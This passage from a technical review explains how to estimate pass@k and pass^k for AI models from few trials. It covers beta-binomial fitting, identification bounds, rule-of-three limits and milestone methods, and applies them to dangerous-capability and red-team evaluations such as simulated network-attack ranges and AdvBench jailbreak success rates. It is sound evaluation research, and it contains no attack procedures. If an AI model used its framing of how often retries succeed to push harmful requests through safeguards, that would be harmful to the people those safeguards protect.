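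With a uniform prior and n trials per task, the Bayesian estimate equals (n × mean accuracy + 1) / (n + 2). It therefore always ranks models in the same order as mean accuracy, as Hariri and colleagues prove, so the Bayesian calculation isn't what produces these results. When trials are few, the estimate is a worse guide to the score itself. A model with a mean accuracy of 90% from one trial per task gets an estimate of 63%.

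The experiments therefore test how well mean accuracy and pass@k predict a ranking by mean accuracy, so it is not surprising that mean accuracy does better. A ranking by pass@8 should converge to the true pass@8 ranking, which the experiments don't use as the reference. Milletarì and Kundu make the general point that single-attempt success, success with retries and repeated success measure different things, and that none can replace the others.

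Hariri and colleagues also ran a simulation with known success probabilities, in which all the methods eventually converged to the same ranking, but different methods don't always converge. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 ranks first of 18 models by pass@1 and ninth by pass@20. Kimi-K3 ranks sixth by pass@1 and first by pass@20, where it scores 93.9% against 79.1% for Opus 5. The intervals are far apart, so more trials would be very unlikely to make the two rankings agree.

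Their practical argument is stronger when a user needs only one attempt, or when there is good reason to think both metrics rank the systems in the same order. Pass@k can be a poor way to separate strong systems. If one system has p = 0.9 on every task and another has p = 0.85, their pass@4 scores are 99.99% and 99.95%, and an evaluator would need a huge number of trials to tell them apart. Their pass^4 scores are 65.6% and 52.2%. A larger standard error doesn't always make a ranking less stable, because the gaps between systems can also be larger.

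The exact formula for a single task gives a closed-form variance for pass@k, contrary to the paper's objection that none exists, and the per-task variances add up across a fixed benchmark. The Bayesian interval covers only trial noise, so it also describes the fixed benchmark. Even with the benchmark fixed, it took about 200 trials per question to separate two simulated models with true mean accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions.

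Their proposal sensibly reports ties, giving neighbouring models the same rank unless the gap between them is clear. Even with 80 trials per problem, far more than most evaluators run, the 20 models fell into 11 to 14 distinct ranks, depending on the problem set.

Rankings by pass^k need the same caution. Milletarì and Kundu cite an anonymous 2026 manuscript, *Are Agent Reliability Rankings Real?*, for its analysis of the metric's uncertainty with few trials. At the top of the Thinkingbox ranking, for example, Claude Opus 5 has a pass^20 of 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra 46.9%, although Astra is only fifth by mean accuracy. The two scores may also come from different formulas. Opus 5's score equals the share of tasks it completed in all 20 trials, 241 of 507, as the combinatorial estimator would give. Astra completed 231 tasks in all 20 trials, or 45.6%. Its higher score fits the plug-in formula that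 the paper describes.

Opus 5 leads by ten tasks under the combinatorial estimator. That lead would be significant under McNemar's test only if at most 26 tasks had 20 successes for one model and fewer for the other. The number of such tasks is probably much higher for two models from different developers, since a single failure in 20 trials is enough to change a task's status.

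## Estimating performance at k larger than the number of trials

Evaluators often need estimates for a k that would require more trials per task than they can run. A company with five trials per task may want pass^60 because its agent will handle the same request dozens of times, or pass@1000 because an attacker can retry a prompt many times. When a task has fewer than k trials, evaluators can't get an unbiased estimate from its counts alone, so they have to use data from the other tasks and make an assumption.

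Suppose a task has no successes in five trials. It may be impossible, or it may have a success probability p of 0.1. It is probably close to impossible if nearly all the other tasks have either zero or five successes, but more likely to be merely hard if many of them have one or two. Most methods make this reasoning precise by fitting a distribution of p across tasks and computing the metric from that distribution.

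### Fitting a beta distribution to the counts

The beta-binomial model treats each task's p as a draw from a beta distribution and its number of successes as binomial. The beta distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). If both are well below 1, most tasks are either very hard or very easy, and if both are large, most tasks have a p close to the mean.

The formulas use the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The fit takes four steps:

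1. Record the number of trials n and successes c for each task. Tasks can have different values of n.
2. For a candidate α and β, compute the probability of each task's count, C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β). This is the binomial probability of c successes, averaged over the beta distribution of p.
3. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities over all tasks, and search for the α and β that make the sum as large as possible. This is a maximum-likelihood fit.
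4. Put the fitted values into the formulas for the metrics:
   - pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)
   - pass^k = B(α + k, β) / B(α, β)

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses this likelihood to forecast pass@k. Tironi and colleagues give the closed forms for both pass@k and pass^k.

The ratio B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) is the chance that all k attempts fail on a task drawn at random. For a whole number k, it equals the product

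β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier attempts on the same task failed. The factors rise towards 1 because tasks on which every attempt so far has failed tend to be hard. The pooled estimator uses the same factor every time, so it overstates pass@k.

For example, suppose an evaluator runs two trials on each of 90 tasks. Thirty tasks have no successes, thirty have one and thirty have two. With α = β = 1, which makes the beta distribution uniform, the model gives each count a probability of 1/3. This matches the data exactly, so it is the best fit. The chance of ten failures is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the estimated pass@10 is 0.909. By the same calculation, the estimated pass^10 is 0.091. The plug-in estimate of pass@10 would be 0.666, because it treats the thirty tasks without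 a success as impossible.

In code, it is best to work with logarithms, where `lgamma` is the logarithm of the gamma function:

```
log_B(x, y) = lgamma(x) + lgamma(y) - lgamma(x + y)

score(alpha, beta):
    total = 0
    for each task with c successes in n trials:
        total = total + log_B(alpha + c, beta + n - c) - log_B(alpha, beta)
    return total

search for the alpha > 0 and beta > 0 with the highest score

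pass@k = 1 - exp(log_B(alpha, beta + k) - log_B(alpha, beta))
pass^k =     exp(log_B(alpha + k, beta) - log_B(alpha, beta))
```

The code leaves out C(n, c) because it doesn't depend on α or β.

This approach is often called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data. If an agent fails every trial on every task, the fitted α approaches 0 and so does the estimated pass@k, whereas the estimate stays above 0 with the fixed uniform prior described earlier.

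The formulas in step 4 estimate the score for the task population. To estimate the score for the fixed benchmark, the evaluator can update the fitted distribution separately for each task. A task with c successes in n trials then has the distribution Beta(α + c, β + n − c). The evaluator puts each task's updated parameters into the formulas and averages the results over tasks.

### Impossible tasks

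At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the tasks with a very small p, and choosing a beta distribution determines how common those tasks are. Under a beta distribution, the gap between pass@k and 1 eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), and pass^k shrinks in proportion to k^(−β). The fitted pass@k therefore approaches 1 and the fitted pass^k approaches 0. If some tasks in a benchmark are impossible, the true pass@k levels off below 1, so a beta-binomial forecast will eventually be too high.

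One remedy is zero inflation, which assumes that p = 0 for a share z of the tasks and follows a beta distribution for the rest. Pass@k is then (1 − z) × (1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)). In the 2026 workshop paper *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues study fitted priors of this kind on three coding benchmarks. They find explicit zero inflation particularly informative where p is at or near zero for many tasks. They also use the fitted model to judge when further sampling is likely to solve more tasks, and they note that this judgement depends on how well the fitted prior approximates the true distribution of p.

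A drawback of zero inflation is that it is hard to tell an impossible task from a very hard one from only a few trials. A task with p = 0.0005 will almost always fail five times in a row, just like a task with p = 0, but its pass@1000 is 39%. The estimate of z therefore relies heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution for the other tasks.

Tironi and colleagues make the model more flexible by using a weighted mixture of up to four beta distributions. The metrics are still easy to compute, since each is the weighted average of its values for the components. They choose the number of components using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A mixture with H components has 3H − 1 parameters, and n trials per task can determine at most n of them, so five trials allow at most two components.

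### Extending the pass@k curve

An older approach fits a formula directly to the pass@k curve, without modeling the distribution of p. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports results from up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Repeated sampling greatly raised the share of problems solved at least once. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's share rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

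Brown and colleagues found that many of the curves roughly follow

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are fitted constants, both negative for a rising curve that levels off at 1. Suppose pass@1 is 10% and pass@100 is 50%. Their logarithms are −2.30 and −0.69, so multiplying k by 100 multiplied the logarithm by 0.30. If the pattern continues, pass@10,000 has a logarithm of −0.21, which gives 81%.

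The formula does not fit every curve. Brown and colleagues point out that the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly departs from it on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proof problems. With 10,000 samples each, none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, which leaves no curve to fit. Predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning is also harder than describing the complete curve.

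Averaging over tasks can produce a power law. For a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k, but the average over tasks can fall much more slowly if enough tasks have a p near zero. In the example with a uniform distribution, the average is 1/(k + 1). Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues developed this explanation in 2025. They also fitted a beta distribution, but to binned success rates instead of directly to the counts.

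Kazdan and colleagues criticise both kinds of fit. The regression they examine fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. This formula differs from the one above, and in their tests it often predicted a pass@k greater than 1. Ordinary regression also assumes that errors are independent and have equal variance, but the estimates for different k come from the same trials and have different variances.

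Extrapolation can also fail when the power law holds only at large k, because the early part of the curve may have a different slope. Suppose the average chance of k failures is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0.153 at k = 10. Extending that slope on a log-log plot gives 0.0036 at k = 1000, but the true value is 0.026, about seven times as high. The second term is small at first but falls so slowly that it eventually accounts for nearly all the failures.

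Kazdan and colleagues found that Schaeffer's binned fit puts too many tasks near p = 0. In their tests, it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

### Giving hard tasks more trials

Kazdan and colleagues also change how the evaluator allocates trials among tasks. Each new trial goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. Once an easy task has been solved, it gets no more trials until every other task has as many successes, so most trials go to tasks that haven't been solved.

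A calculation with known success probabilities supports this. To minimise the variance of the plug-in pass@k, an evaluator should allocate trials to each task in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1000, a task with p = 0.0005 should get roughly 3,000 times as many trials as one with p = 0.01, because the second task is almost certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts. The evaluator doesn't know p in advance, so the rule based on successes is only an approximation.

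Choosing the number of trials based on the results would bias the combinatorial estimator, as explained earlier, but it does not distort the beta-binomial fit in the same way. The rule for choosing the number depends only on results already seen, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β, and the best-fitting values stay the same.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the combined method on recorded data with 10,000 attempts per problem. The data covered mathematics, programming and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where "success" means an attack got the model to comply. They predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from small samples of the attempts, and their forecasts were the closest across the models and benchmarks to the values from all 10,000 attempts.

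It is harder to say how much the extra trials on hard tasks contributed. The paper acknowledges that their effect was difficult to isolate on the real data, and relies on simulations instead. In one simulation, 64 tasks had success probabilities drawn from a uniform distribution, and the evaluator had 256 trials in total to estimate pass@1000. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was:

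| Method | Equal trials per task | More trials on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Binned beta fit | 17.4 points | 5.1 points |

The uniform distribution is a beta distribution, so this test strongly favours the beta-binomial fit. A less favourable simulation made half the tasks impossible and gave the other half p = 0.3. With equal trials per task, the forecast of pass@1000 was too high, because the results didn't show whether the failed tasks were impossible or just hard. Concentrating trials on the failed tasks brought the forecast towards the true value much faster.

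The forecast may be wrong even with unlimited trials. Kazdan and colleagues prove that it converges to the pass@k of the best-fitting beta distribution, which they acknowledge may differ from the benchmark's true pass@k.

### Predicting k = 60 from five trials

Tironi and colleagues ran the most direct test of forecasts from very few trials. They fitted their beta mixture to five trials per task from the recorded data described earlier, predicted the results at k = 60, and compared the predictions with the estimates from all 80 trials.

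The table shows the average error in percentage points, with the plug-in estimator first and the fitted mixture second. The "combined" column averages the errors for pass^60 and for the mean of pass@1 through pass@60.

| Collection | Combined | pass@60 | pass^60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 30 tasks per benchmark | 12.9 → 4.8 | 12.3 → 4.6 | 17.0 → 5.8 |
| Newer competition mathematics, 30 to 53 tasks | 14.8 → 6.6 | 8.8 → 3.8 | 23.4 → 9.9 |
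| Science questions, 3,600 tasks | 13.7 → 1.4 | 17.9 → 1.6 | 14.5 → 1.8 |

The plug-in estimator is easy to improve on when k is twelve times n, so the remaining errors are more informative than the improvement. On the small benchmarks, these errors are large enough to hide many differences between models. The errors were much smaller on the science collection, probably in part because the distribution of counts can be estimated much more precisely from 3,600 tasks than from 30. The science collection also had different questions and only four model configurations, which may have contributed to the smaller errors.

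The mixture's flexibility contributed little, because the selection rule chose a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits, including every fit to five trials on the science questions. These results are therefore mostly evidence about the ordinary beta-binomial model.

More trials improved the forecasts. In half of the 104 model-benchmark combinations, 15 or fewer trials per task were enough for an average error of at most 3 points at k = 60, compared with 35 trials for the plug-in estimator. An evaluator can't use this as a stopping rule, because calculating the error requires all 80 trials.

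Direct estimates were better once the number of trials reached k. For pass@k on the 30-task mathematics benchmarks, the combinatorial estimator's average error was 0.9 points when k was no larger than n, and the mixture's was 1.7. The combinatorial estimator also had the lower error on the other collections and metrics. The comparison somewhat favours it, since the reference applies the same formula to a larger set of trials that includes the sample. But it is also unbiased, so there is little reason to use a model instead when n is at least k.

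The model can also provide error bars. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a hierarchical Bayesian model for the pass@k of a whole dataset, and say they don't know how best to construct a conventional interval. Tironi and colleagues instead compute an approximate interval. They estimate the uncertainty in α, β and the mixture weights from the curvature of the likelihood, then use the delta method to convert it into an interval for the metric.

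With five trials on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, these intervals were wide, averaging 25 points for pass@60 and 30 points for pass^60. All 60 intervals (one for each of 20 models on three metrics) contained the reference value. This is a weak test, because the intervals allow for a different choice of tasks, while the reference comes from the same 30 tasks. The intervals also leave out any error from fitting the wrong type of distribution. With thousands of tasks, the intervals can be very narrow, and this error may be larger than the uncertainty they include.

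### Why more tasks don't settle the question

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that more tasks can't generally replace more trials per task. With n trials per task, even unlimited tasks would determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. These averages are the true values of pass^1 to pass^n.

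The proof compares what the counts determine with what pass@k requires:

1. The expected share of tasks with c successes is the average over tasks of the binomial probability of c. As in the earlier proof for a single task, this probability contains no power of p above n, so the share depends only on the first n moments.
2. The combinatorial formula for pass^k turns the counts back into those moments. The full set of count shares and the first n moments therefore contain the same information.
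3. Pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which contains powers of p up to k. With two trials per task, for example, pass@3 equals 3 × pass^1 − 3 × pass^2 + pass^3, and the counts don't determine pass^3.
4. The remaining step is to show that different values of the missing moments really are possible. This requires two distributions with the same counts and a different pass@k.

The earlier example with 90 tasks and two trials each is enough to show the last step. A uniform distribution of p produces zero, one and two successes equally often. So do the other two distributions in this table:

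| Distribution of p | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.091 |
| A quarter of tasks at 0, the rest at 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.013 |
| A quarter of tasks at 1, the rest at 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.250 |

In the middle row, the expected share of tasks with no successes is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9, which is 1/3. The share with two successes is 3/4 × 4/9, also 1/3. Even a million tasks with two trials each would therefore not distinguish the three distributions. Fitting the beta-binomial model would give a pass@10 of 0.909 in each case, with a tiny standard error.

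The two lower rows also give the lowest and highest pass@10, 0.750 and 0.987, of any distribution that produces equal shares of zero, one and two successes. Singh and Singh calculate such a range, which they call the sharp identified interval, for larger n in the same way. One end comes from a distribution with some tasks at exactly p = 0, and the other from a distribution with some tasks at exactly p = 1.

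One example compares the uniform distribution of success probabilities with a distribution that has only finitely many. With 64 trials per task, both give the same distribution of success counts. But the chance that all k attempts fail falls like 1/k under the uniform distribution, while it eventually falls exponentially under the other.

The problem remains even if the distribution must be smooth. Singh and Singh also construct two smooth distributions with the same counts, where the chance of k failures eventually falls like 1/k for one and 1/k² for the other. A fitted power-law exponent therefore depends partly on the chosen model, even with unlimited tasks.

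In some special cases, however, the first n moments allow only one distribution of p. If two trials of the same task always agree, every task must have a p of 0 or 1, so pass@k equals mean accuracy for every k. If pass^2 is exactly the square of the mean accuracy, p can't vary between tasks, and the pooled formula is correct. Real benchmarks rarely match these cases exactly.

The theorem concerns tasks drawn from a population, where the evaluator learns about the distribution of p from the pooled counts. It does not formally apply to a fixed list of tasks, where each task has its own p and its own trials help to estimate it. Even then, the evaluator can't measure small values of p well with only n trials per task.

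### Possible values of pass@1000

To see how much this matters, Singh and Singh used the 10,000 recorded attempts per problem from Brown and colleagues. They treated each problem's observed success rate as its true p and calculated the exact distribution of counts for 16 or 64 trials. They found every value of pass@1000 consistent with those counts. The results below are their failure rates converted to pass@1000.

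| Model and benchmark | From 10,000 trials | Possible range, n = 16 | Possible range, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.79% | 99.52% to 99.79% | 99.79% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

MATH and GSM8K are sets of math problems, and the GSM8K problems are at grade-school level. For the larger model on MATH, the highest possible failure rate at n = 16 is about 2,600 times the lowest. For CodeContests, the highest is about 1.5 times the lowest, although the CodeContests range is much wider in percentage points.

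The narrow ranges at n = 64 assume that the evaluator knows the probability of every possible count exactly, as if there were unlimited tasks. A benchmark of 128 tasks gives only a rough estimate of these probabilities, so the ranges are less reassuring than they look. The calculation is also extremely sensitive to small numerical errors. At n = 64, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic couldn't resolve any of the four cases, and only 120-digit arithmetic resolved them all. No real evaluation could measure the probabilities nearly that precisely.

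The width of the range is also hard to guess from a summary of the hard tasks. In a synthetic test, Singh and Singh changed only the success probabilities of the easy tasks, keeping the hard tasks and the failure rate at k = 1000 fixed. The relative width of the range changed by a factor of 28 at n = 16 and by a factor of more than 10^16 at n = 64. An isolated hard task can be easy to detect when all the other tasks are easy, but it is hard to detect when difficulty varies continuously across tasks.

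### How the beta-binomial forecasts did

Singh and Singh also fitted a beta-binomial model to the counts from 64 trials and compared its forecasts with reference values from all 10,000 trials. For this comparison, they allowed for the possibility that a problem with no successes in 10,000 trials has a small positive p. This matters most for CodeContests, where 87 of the 140 problems had no successes. Treating those problems as impossible gives the pass@1000 of 28.7% in the table above, while allowing for a small p gives about 32%.

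| Model and benchmark | Reference pass@1000 | Beta-binomial forecast | Forecast failure rate ÷ reference failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 93.4% | 91.3% | 1.33 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 97.0% | 95.7% | 1.43 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.79% | 99.999% | 0.005 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 31.9% | 27.7% | 1.06 |

All four forecasts fall outside the 95% intervals for the reference values. The relative error is largest for GSM8K because a single problem accounts for nearly all the failures at k = 1000. The model solved that problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts and solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A beta distribution that fits the easy problems assigns almost no probability to values near p = 0.0013.

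In percentage points, however, the errors range from 0.2 to 4.2, no worse than those Tironi and colleagues found on small benchmarks. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A beta-binomial forecast may be accurate enough to estimate what share of tasks a system will solve in 1,000 attempts, but its estimate of the share left unsolved can still be wrong by a factor of 200. That error could matter more to someone comparing two systems that both solve nearly every task.

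Good predictions on held-out trials are evidence that the distribution of p on those benchmarks is close enough to a beta distribution at the values of k tested. This evidence applies best to similar tasks, systems and ranges of k. Forecasts still depend on the beta assumption, because another benchmark could produce the same counts and have a different pass@k. Singh and Singh accept that parametric forecasts can be useful, and ask only that evaluators present them as model-dependent.

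Someone with five trials per task can't run this check at k = 60. They could fit the model to three trials and predict pass@5, but distributions with the same first five moments have the same pass@5 even if their pass@60 differs widely. A meaningful check requires many more trials on at least some tasks. Even the existing data stop at 10,000 attempts, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure success probabilities below about 0.0001. AI developers with hundreds of millions of users may care about values of k far above 10,000.

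### A bound that doesn't need a model

Singh and Singh give a simple interval for pass@k that makes no assumption about the distribution of p. It uses only the number of tasks with no successes in n trials, and it works for any k of at least n:

1. Find the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of tasks in the population that would fail all n trials. Call its ends a and b.
2. Pass@k is then between 1 − b and 1 − a^(k/n).

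The lower limit holds because a system that fails all k attempts on a task has also failed the first n, so the failure rate at k cannot be higher than at n. The upper limit follows from Jensen's inequality, since the failure rate would fall fastest if all tasks were equally hard. The interval contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated evaluations if the tasks are independent draws from the population and the trials on each task are independent.

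Suppose an evaluator runs ten trials on each of 100 tasks, and 20 tasks have no successes. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that a task has no successes in ten trials is 12.7% to 29.2%. Pass@50 is therefore between 70.8% and 1 − 0.127⁵, or about 99.997%. The upper limit is nearly useless, but the lower limit supports the claim that the system would solve at least 70.8% of such tasks, on average, given 50 attempts at each.

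The interval is very wide when k is much larger than n. Singh and Singh used the recorded data to simulate evaluations with 16 trials per task. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, the true pass@1000 was 93%, but the typical lower limit was 58%. For CodeContests, the true value was 29% and the typical lower limit was 10%. The upper limits were practically 100%.

The same argument works for pass^k with successes and failures swapped, but the upper limit is then the useful one. If 20 of the 100 tasks succeed in all ten trials, the upper limit on pass^50 is 29.2%, however the success probabilities are distributed.

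## Judging claims about best-of-k capability

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may run a task ten times and conclude that a system can't do it, or that a new system does it better than the old one. Ten results are weak evidence for either claim, especially if the people who might misuse the system can try a thousand times.

### "The system cannot do this task"

If a task's success probability is p, all n trials fail with probability (1 − p)^n. When all n do fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this probability is 5%. For ten failures in ten trials, the limit is 0.26. A system that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten trials in about 6% of evaluations.

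For a long run of n failures, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a seminal discussion of why seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, an evaluator needs 29 failures and no successes to put p below 0.1, 299 to put it below 0.01, and 2,995 to put it below 0.001.

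Putting the limit on p into the formula for pass@n gives 1 − 0.05, or 0.95, whatever n is. Ten straight failures therefore can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts, and a thousand straight failures can't rule out the same chance for the next thousand. For any other k, the limit on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n):

| Failures, with no successes | Limit on p | Limit on pass@10 | Limit on pass@100 |
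|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 25.9% |

To show that someone with k attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 58 × k failures and no successes.

These limits are the highest values that fit the data, not estimates, and the true p may well be zero. But much lower values of p are also dangerous. With p = 0.05, all ten trials fail 60% of the time, yet someone with 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

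The limits also apply only to the set-up that the evaluator tested. A determined user can rewrite the prompt after each failure or pay for longer attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

Published results don't always include enough information to calculate an upper limit on p. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report zero or near-zero results. Anthropic reported the number of challenges solved under pass@30. In a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, with between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. An unsolved challenge could therefore have a p of up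 to 45% after 5 attempts, but only up to 9.5% after 30. If a report gives 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule, readers can't be sure that there were no successes.

### What many similar tasks add

Failures on many similar tasks are much stronger evidence about the average task. Suppose a system fails all ten trials on each of 100 tasks drawn independently from a population. With 95% confidence, the population's pass@10 is then at most 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 3.0%, however p varies across tasks.

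The benefit shrinks as k grows. By the model-free bound in the previous section, the same 1,000 failures limit the population's pass@100 to 26% and its pass@1000 to 95%.

The result for the population also doesn't carry over to each task in it. A pass@10 of 3% could mean that the system always solves 3% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Someone who wants to misuse the system can look for the tasks it solves, so the average may not matter much to them.

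### "The newer system is better"

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how little ten runs can establish about an improvement. The tests used "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

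The success rate doubled, but the exact 95% intervals for p are about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test takes the nine successes in 20 runs as given and calculates how often randomly dividing the runs into two groups of ten would split the successes at least this unevenly. This happens 37% of the time (p = 0.37). With three successes for the earlier checkpoint, the newer one would have needed to succeed in at least nine of its ten runs for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

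The high p-value isn't evidence that the two checkpoints are equally good. Even if their true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time.

AISI also found that the newer checkpoint finished a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, an exact test combining both exercises gives a p-value of about 0.07. This makes a real improvement more plausible, but the evidence is still weaker than the doubled success rate suggests.

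Showing that a system *can* do something takes far fewer successes than showing that it does so reliably. Three completions of Cooling Tower are enough to show that the newer checkpoint can finish it, provided the completions were genuine. The difference between the checkpoints on The Last Ones may not matter much to someone who can retry, since the combinatorial estimates of pass@5 are 92% for the earlier checkpoint and 100% for the newer one.

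A single run can also change a headline. Digital Today reported that another model, GPT-5.5, finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. A reader could take either figure as different from the earlier Mythos checkpoint's result or as tied with it.

It is even harder to show that a newer system is *safer* when harmful outputs are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers 520 trials of a system that may have half the harm rate of an unimproved one. If the unimproved rate is 1%, seeing no harmful outputs is about 14 times as likely if the rate has halved as if it hasn't changed. If the unimproved rate is 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence of an improvement.

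### Estimating very low success rates

Since direct testing needs so many trials, Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed two indirect methods in 2024. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both and found that the estimates were usually too low.

The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each step with the earlier ones already done, measures its success rate there, and multiplies the rates. If four steps each have a success rate of 10%, the whole task has a success rate of 0.01%. The evaluator would need about 10,000 attempts at the whole task to see one success, but only about ten attempts at each step to see one success there.

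Højmark and colleagues used ten multi-step tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark, with GPT-4o on most of them and GPT-3.5-turbo on the easier ones. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. They first counted a full run as a success only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone in the right order. Under that rule, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one task. When they instead counted any run with a correct final answer, which is what a user would care about, seven of the ten true rates fell outside the intervals, and the method consistently underestimated them.

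The estimates were too low because the method only counts successes that follow the prescribed route. An agent can fill in a crossword in many orders, but a fixed list of milestones covers just one. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which should suit the method, so they expect a larger bias on complex real-world work. With 100 full runs per task, they could not measure true success rates much below 1%, so the experiment doesn't show how large the bias is for very rare successes.

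The other method, expert best-of-N, uses a human expert to guide the model. At each step the model produces several continuations, and the evaluator ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success probability by 1 / (i × (i + 1)).

This factor is at most 1/2, even when the model's first choice is fine and nearly every other continuation would also have worked. Ten such steps give an estimate of at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, for an agent that might succeed almost every time. In the experiments, the method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates correlated little with the true rates. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable for safety decisions.

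Importance sampling gives the correct factor. It draws outputs from a distribution in which successes are more common, then weights each success by its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the new distribution. The expert's choices change the distribution, but the factor of 1 / (i × (i + 1)) doesn't equal that ratio.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what the milestone method can establish when every trial fails. It reanalyses a four-milestone task from the original 2024 work, on which two early Gemini models failed all ten trials at each milestone. If 40 complete attempts had failed, the one-sided 97.5% upper limit on p would be 8.8%. Under the milestone assumptions, the limit for a complete attempt is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. This limit is nearly 1,500 times lower for the same number of failures,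 and the entire reduction comes from assuming that the agent must pass all four milestones separately.

The result also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many milestone attempts an agent could make before the upper limit on its chance of finishing the task exceeds 1%. The number is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed, because it can then retry each step separately. Agents that save their files or keep access to a computer between attempts are closer to the second case. The limits don't hold if there is another route to the goal or if attempts share a hidden cause of success. For example, an agent that happens to know the right technique might pass all four milestones at once.

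*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses other methods from the statistics of rare events. It estimates how likely each query in a small set is to trigger a behaviour, then extrapolates to the much larger number of queries in deployment. This assumes that the test queries resemble those users will send and that the fitted trend continues.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to the outputs of a fixed agentic model for a given input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies conditional probabilities, as the milestone method does, but uses levels of a numerical score instead of fixed steps. It estimates only how often a particular token is the model's top choice, for probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. None of these methods is yet a standard way to measure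 whether an agent can complete a long task, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy.

### When guessing raises pass@k

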